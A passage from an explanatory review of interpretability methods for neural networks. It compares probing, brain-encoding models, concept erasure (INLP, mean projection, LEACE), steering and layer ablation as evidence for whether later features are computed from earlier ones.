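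They also say that a good fit requires a high dimension, which seems less well supported. In the smaller version of WavLM, a speech model, intrinsic dimension didn't track the fit to fMRI (correlation −0.14), because the model predicted brain activity mainly through low-level similarity to the auditory cortex.

The middle peak is hard to interpret as evidence for stages. Cheng and colleagues interpret it as the point where a model stops building features of the text and starts using them to predict the next word. Their probe results fit this interpretation, since properties related to meaning were easiest to decode near the peak and surface properties became harder to decode with depth. But this evidence for an order comes from the probes. In the brain data, the best predictions mostly come from one region of the network, and the main sign that different layers match different brain areas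 is that voxels near the primary auditory cortex didn't show the preference for middle layers.

Language experiments have a further problem that experiments with shuffled pictures mostly avoid. People hear a story in order, and fMRI signals change slowly, so each scan resembles the ones just before and after it. If researchers choose test scans at random, nearly every test scan has close neighbours in the training data. For example, if successive scans correlate at 0.8 and the correlation decays exponentially with the time between scans, the two adjacent scans predict 2 × 0.8²/(1 + 0.8²), or 78%, of a scan's variance without any information about the words.

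A regression can exploit this through any feature that drifts slowly through the story, such as the topic or the position in the text. Cagnetta and Acevedo found that deeper layers tend to hold more slowly changing features, so a careless split could favour those layers and produce a gradient with depth. The remedy is to hold out whole stories, the same kind of grouped split that protects probes from near-copies. Cheng and colleagues did this for fMRI, testing on three separate stories. The ECoG data come from a single podcast, so the best available protection there is a long gap between the training and test stretches.

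## How can one test whether later features are computed from earlier ones?

Probes, encoding models and similarity analysis describe a network's activations without changing the network, so they can't establish that a later feature is computed from an earlier one. To test that, one has to change the earlier feature and rerun the layers above it to see whether the later feature changes, or use a network whose wiring is already known. Sexton and Love also intervened on a network, by replacing a layer with translated brain activity, but they tested whether a brain area matches a layer.

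### Features that the task never needed

A network can store a feature that doesn't help with its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They built training sets in which one property never varied. In one set, for example, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help a network choose between the three answers. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of network on equally large samples of the ordinary data. They then froze all the networks and probed them for the property, using sentences in which it did vary. The table gives probe accuracy in per cent for one recurrent network, where chance is 50.

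| Property | Pretrained word vectors, property varied | Pretrained, property constant | Random word vectors, property varied | Random, property constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

Holding the property constant made almost no difference to the probes' accuracy. Much of that accuracy came from word vectors pretrained on other text. But even when the networks started from random word vectors, those that had never needed the property encoded it about as well as the others.

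Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task in which one string "follows" from another if both begin with the same letter. They inserted the letter c, which did not affect the answer, at random into half the strings. A probe still detected the letter with accuracy well above chance. Probe accuracy was lower for smaller networks, although they did the main task equally well. This suggests that a network with spare capacity keeps irrelevant information because nothing in training removes it.

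So a probing curve may track by-products, and the order in which by-products appear is weak evidence of how the network computes anything. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) reports a similar problem when comparing models. How well a probe could recover syntax trees from a model's activations didn't explain how well the model did on grammar tests. The two were correlated on some individual tasks, but probes designed to ignore syntax produced such correlations too.

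### Erasing a feature

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed testing whether a network uses a feature by deleting it.

1. Train a linear probe to predict the feature from a layer's activation vectors.
2. Remove from every vector the part that the probe reads. For a probe with a single direction $w$, Barez and colleagues write this as
$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$
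3. Train a new probe on the altered vectors, remove what it reads, and repeat until no linear probe does better than always giving the most common answer.
4. Run the rest of the network on the altered vectors and measure how much worse it performs.
5. Do the same after removing an equal number of random directions.

If $h$ is (3, 1) and $w$ is (1, 1), then $\tilde h$ is (1, −1), which gives the probe a score of 0. Steps 1 to 3 are called iterative nullspace projection, or INLP.

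Elazar and colleagues applied the method to the smaller BERT's final vectors, which have 768 numbers each, then measured how often the model still predicted the right word. The word was visible in the input, so the unaltered model was right 94% of the time.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasing the property | After erasing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
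| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probe accuracy had almost no relation to how much erasing a property harmed performance (p = 0.87). Probes could easily read phrase boundaries, but erasing them did no harm. BERT may still use them. Barez and colleagues point out that a network may hold a second copy of the information or reach the same result by another route, and Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have finished using phrase boundaries before the last layer.

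The damage from erasing part of speech looks meaningful. When Elazar and colleagues masked a word and had BERT predict it, erasing part-of-speech information cut accuracy from 78% to 4% on conjunctions and from 82% to 17% on determiners, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In some sentences, BERT's prediction changed from "and" to "rotate" or from "a" to "final".

The row for grammatical relations is much less informative, because removing 738 of 768 directions leaves the network only 30. In a second control, Elazar and colleagues attached the correct labels to the altered vectors and retrained the output layer. Accuracy recovered fully for the coarser parts of speech but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so the erasure had removed much more than information about the relations.

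### What else the erasure removes

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, reran the experiment with two erasure methods that change the vectors less. Mean projection removes one direction per class, the difference between the average vector for that class and the average for all the others. LEACE removes all the linear information about a feature while changing the vectors as little as possible. Both methods had to remove 41, 45 and 12 directions for the three properties in the table. The table gives word accuracy in per cent.

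| Property | INLP | Random, same number | Mean projection | Random, same number | LEACE | Random, same number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7 | 4.7 | 79.5 | 94.0 | 86.8 | 93.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 14.6 | 4.9 | 65.4 | 93.9 | 71.0 | 94.0 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 73.0 | 90.2 | 86.9 | 94.1 | 90.2 | 94.0 |

With INLP, erasing random directions did more damage than erasing the real ones for two of the three properties. The rerun needed more projections than the original (765 against 585 for the 45 classes), which may be why those results no longer pass the control. The gentler erasers pass it every time, but their estimates are smaller. Erasing the 45 classes with them lowers performance by 23 to 29 points, compared with about 80 for INLP. *LEACE* (2023), the paper that introduced the method, reports similar results for models that predict the next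 word. Erasing part of speech made their predictions much worse, while random erasure had little or no effect. A cruder eraser would have overestimated the effect of removing part of speech.

A more precise eraser still can't separate a feature from whatever correlates with it. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe can use the wrong features even when the right ones would be enough for perfect accuracy. Suppose each activation vector has two numbers, $m$ for the network's main task and $c$ for the concept to erase, and the possible values of $(m, c)$ are (1, 1), (−1, −1), (−1, 3) and (1, −3). The sign of $c$ always gives the concept. But a probe trained to maximize the gap between the classes gives $m$ and $c$ equal weight, because every input is then 1.41 from the boundary. If the probe used $c$ alone,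 the nearest inputs would be 1 from the boundary.

Removing the probe's direction replaces $m$ with $(m - c)/2$, which is 0 for the first two kinds of input. A classifier that used only $m$ can no longer tell these two kinds apart, so one would conclude from amnesic probing that it had been using the concept.

Kumar and colleagues found the same thing in trained networks. They fitted classifiers to detect contradictions between sentences, using data where the concept (the presence of negation words) had only one value, so that the classifiers couldn't rely on it. They then ran INLP. Accuracy on detecting contradictions fell to chance whenever the concept was correlated with the answer in the data used for the erasure.

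Mean projection would handle the four inputs better. If they are equally common, the average vectors for the two concept classes are (0, 2) and (0, −2), so it removes only $c$. If the first two kinds make up 90% of the data, the averages are (0.8, 1.2) and (−0.8, −1.2), so it also removes part of $m$. Any eraser that leaves no linear trace of the concept has to change $m$ in this case, because $m$ now predicts the concept. Choosing inputs where the features vary independently again avoids the problem.

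Researchers can check whether erasing a feature left any of it behind and whether it damaged anything else. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) describes both checks for erasing syntax with LEACE. The test for damage was translating single words from English to Japanese, which needs no syntax. The test for remaining syntax was a new linear probe, which labelled every word correctly in 0% of test sentences in nearly all conditions. This second test is lenient, because a probe that got 70% of words right would get all of a 20-word sentence right less than once in a thousand tries.

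### Why damage at a layer doesn't locate a feature

Elazar and colleagues also erased properties at each layer of BERT and measured how accurately the model predicted words at the end. When the input words were visible, erasing coarse part-of-speech information did the most harm at layer 11, where accuracy fell by 41 points, although probes could easily read the property at every layer. Tenney's group had placed part of speech in the early layers. Elazar and colleagues argued that their method shows which layers are responsible for processing a property, while probing only shows where the property is easy to extract.

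The conclusion about layers is stronger than the evidence supports. The residual stream carries a feature from the layer that writes it to the layers that read it, so erasing it anywhere in between can cause damage, even at layers that don't use it. Later layers can also rebuild what was erased, as another of their experiments shows. When they erased part of speech at any of the first seven layers, probes on the layers above lost only 6 to 13 points, compared with 17 to 46 points when they erased it higher up. The damage may therefore peak at layer 11 just because only one layer is left to rebuild what was erased.

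When the word was hidden, erasing part of speech at layer 2 left probes on later layers at 33–42% accuracy, close to the 32% from always giving the most common answer. The later layers could probably recompute part of speech from a visible word, but less easily from context.

An early disturbance can also grow. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) reports perturbing 1% of the units per layer in Llama 3.1 8B, in successive groups of four layers. Perturbing the early groups did the most harm on tests of grammar, and the errors built up with depth. The paper interprets this as early layers setting up a scaffold for syntax that later layers depend on. That may be right, but a disturbance in the first four layers passes through 28 more, so it could do more harm than a late one whatever those units encode. Because accumulation exaggerates the importance of early damage and repair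 understates it, the shape of a damage curve is poor evidence about stages.

### Erasing one feature and reading another

These experiments measure how erasing a feature affects the network's final output, or whether the feature comes back. A test of dependence has to erase one feature and read a different one. For example, if A becomes readable at layer 3 and B at layer 6, testing whether the network computes B from A requires erasing A and reading B.

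1. Erase A at layer 4, and confirm with new probes, linear and nonlinear, that it is gone.
2. Run the later layers on the altered activations. At each of them, train new probes for B and record how far accuracy falls. The old probes won't do, because they may fail just because the activations have moved.
3. Probe the later layers for A as well. If A has come back by layer 5, the survival of B means little, and the erasure has to cover every layer from 4 up.
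4. Repeat with random erasures that remove as many directions and as much variance.
5. Repeat with another feature that is as easy to read at layer 4 as A but isn't supposed to be an ingredient of B.
6. Reverse the roles by erasing B at layer 7, where both are readable, and probing for A above it.

If B depends on A, erasing A should degrade B much more than the other erasures do, and A should remain when B is erased. If erasing either feature also removes the other, they probably share directions, and the test can't separate dependence from correlation.

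The variance in step 4 matters because a random direction in a vector of 768 numbers holds, on average, only 0.13% of a layer's variance, while the direction for a prominent feature can hold many times that. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) erases three concepts at each layer of BERT and describes random erasures matched in this way ("energy-matched") as the control. Erasing negation at layer 6 cut accuracy on a sentence-pair task from 59% to 45.7%, but at some other layers it improved performance.

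Published studies have run parts of this test. *Joint processing of linguistic properties in brains and language models* (2022) reports probes for several sentence properties after one of them was erased. At layer 1, erasing sentence length cut the accuracy of the sentence-length probe from 74.7% to 43.3%. Erasing one property generally did not affect the others, except where tree depth and the sequence of top-level phrases were involved. The probes were meant to check that each erasure was selective, which is a precondition for testing dependence.

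*Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) comes closest to this test. It splits the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, on a task about months, into parts that depend on different combinations of the inputs. The part for AB matters in earlier layers than the part for ABC, which normally emerges sharply around layer 18. Removing the AB part at layer 15 prevented this. One of the two measures of ABC recovered slightly in later layers, but the other stayed far below normal.

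The disruption at layer 18 after the erasure at layer 15 is direct evidence of dependence, and much better evidence than a pair of probing curves. It covers the first half of the test. However, removing any equally large part of layer 15 might also have disrupted layer 18. Controls using matched random erasures and an unrelated feature could rule this out.

The ablations in *H-Probes* support a weaker claim. Removing the directions that encode distances between reasoning steps hurt the performance of two 14-billion-parameter models on school mathematics problems more than removing the same number of random directions did. The models therefore use something in those directions to reach their answers, but the result doesn't show which intermediate features, if any, they compute from those directions.

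### When reading and intervening disagree

Probing and intervention can give different results for the same layer. *Model Internal Sleuthing* reported middle layers where steering weakened but probe accuracy stayed high, and Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, found the opposite mismatch using function vectors. To make a function vector, he averaged a model's activations over prompts that contain worked examples of a task, such as countries followed by their capitals, and subtracted the average over prompts without examples. Adding this vector to the residual stream can make the model do the task without examples in the prompt.

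One study compared steering with the logit lens, which applies a model's own output layer to an intermediate layer and lists the highest-scoring tokens. Across 12 tasks on six models, both methods passed a 10% threshold in 58 of the 72 combinations. In ten, steering worked although the lens didn't find the answer at any layer, and in three, the lens found the answer but steering failed. On the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, adding the vector for capitals at layer 4 gave 88% correct answers, but the lens had the right token among its top ten at most 5.6% of the time.

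Nadaf interprets function vectors as instructions to compute something. This makes the mismatch less surprising, because the vector encodes the task rather than the answer that the lens is used to decode. A probe for the task might well succeed at layer 4. The best layer for an intervention can come long before the layer where its result is readable, which matters for claims about stages.

Part of the gap probably comes from the scoring. Steering counts as correct if the answer appears anywhere in the first few generated tokens (five, for capitals), while the lens is scored only on the next token. At the last layer, the lens gives the model's own prediction for that token. Its score there was close to zero on the capitals task, even with steering, so the answer must often have come later or in a form that the scoring didn't count.

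Nadaf also trained a probe with a hidden layer, along with Hewitt and Liang's control task, and this probe found the answer in five of the ten cases. The other five are weaker evidence that the answer is absent than they seem, because three of them concern the colours of objects. There are so few possible answers in those three cases that the control probe reached 88% or more, which left the real probe almost no room to do better.

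*What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) combines reading and erasing on a larger scale. It covers three networks trained on EEG recordings, five clinical tasks such as sleep staging and seizure detection, and 63 hand-defined features such as the power in a frequency band. For each of the 945 combinations of network, task and feature, the researchers trained a linear probe at every layer, erased the feature at the layer where the probe did best, and measured how much performance dropped on people the networks hadn't seen.

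| Result | Combinations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Readable, and erasing it hurts | 648 | 68.6% |
| Readable, but no reliable damage | 199 | 21.1% |
| Not readable | 98 | 10.4% |

Roughly one in four readable features therefore had no demonstrated role. The count of useful features is probably too high, because the random erasures matched the number of values in the feature, which isn't always the number of directions the real erasure removed. Many features are also strongly correlated, so erasing one partly erases others. Merging near-duplicates left the totals for each family of features about the same, but it doesn't show which member of a group a network relies on.

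Six features also tied for the largest drop, 0.529, on a task and network where the score started at only 0.700. Six identical falls to about 0.17 look more like a collapsed classifier than six equally important features.

### Removing and swapping whole layers

Researchers can also intervene on a network without labelled features. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers of language models or swapped neighbouring ones, and found that the models still made most of the same predictions. They proposed that the models work in four stages, first assembling words from tokens, then building features, then combining these into predictions of the next word, and finally sharpening the prediction.

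If every layer needed the finished output of the one before, swapping two layers would ruin the models' performance. Their robustness to such swaps is evidence against a strict layer-by-layer entailment hierarchy, but it is compatible with dependence between layers that are further apart, which the residual stream allows.

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) intervenes on one layer and measures how much the computation in each later layer changes. Layers in the first half of the network influenced later ones considerably, but those in the second half had little influence on the layers above them and seemed mainly to refine the prediction of the next word. A further analysis kept the change from propagating through the layers in between, which identifies pairs where one layer builds directly on another.

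This is evidence that later layers depend on earlier ones, and it suggests that much of the feature building happens in the first half of the network. It doesn't show which features are involved, because the evidence would look the same whether layer 9 depended on layer 5 for a word's identity, a copy of its position, or its part of speech.

### Networks whose wiring is known

The most reliable way to check whether a method detects dependence is to try it on a network where the answer is known, such as the classifiers that Kumar and colleagues trained not to use a concept. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, did this for methods that compare networks with brains. They replaced the brain recordings with activations from networks of known architecture, then checked whether linear encoding models and CKA could identify the right architecture. Success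 varied a good deal and depended on factors unrelated to the architecture, such as the choice of test images.

The two versions of the four-pixel network can be used to check erasure in the same way. The first computes C from unit A, which detects whether pixels 1 and 2 are both on, and unit P, which does the same for pixels 3 and 4. The second computes C from four units that each detect whether at least one of two pixels is on. Suppose an investigator applies mean projection to A in layer 1 of each version, which sets the activation along the removed direction to its average value.

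- In the version that uses A, the direction lies almost entirely along unit A. Freezing it leaves C responding only to P, so C is wrong for 3 of the 16 images.
- In the version without A, all four units are always on when A holds and are each on two thirds of the time when it doesn't, so the direction is the sum of the four. Erasing it fixes the sum at 3. C needs a sum of 4, so it never switches on and is wrong for 7 images.

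The erasure does more than twice as much damage in the network that doesn't compute A. No choice of eraser fully solves this, because A implies C, so anything that helps to predict C also helps to predict A. Step 1 of the dependence test would give some warning here, because even the best possible probe on layer 1 of the second version gets A right for only 13 images, compared with 12 for always answering "no". In a larger network, however, A might be easy to read from some unrelated part of the layer.

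Activation patching can distinguish the two versions. Barez and colleagues describe it as taking the part of the activations that a probe reads in one input's run and copying it into another's. The investigator runs an image with only pixels 3 and 4 on, where A is off, and copies the activation along the A direction into the run for an image with only pixels 1 and 2 on. In the version that uses A, this turns unit A off, and C turns off because P is also off. In the other version, the sum of the four units is 4 for both images, so the copy changes nothing and C stays on.

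The test depends on the choice of source image. Copying from a blank image would switch C off in both versions, because the four units sum to 0 there. The image with pixels 3 and 4 on is informative because C is on in it while A is off, which breaks the correlation between them. To find such an input, an investigator has to know that C can occur without A, and for features of natural language or photographs she may have to guess what else could produce C.
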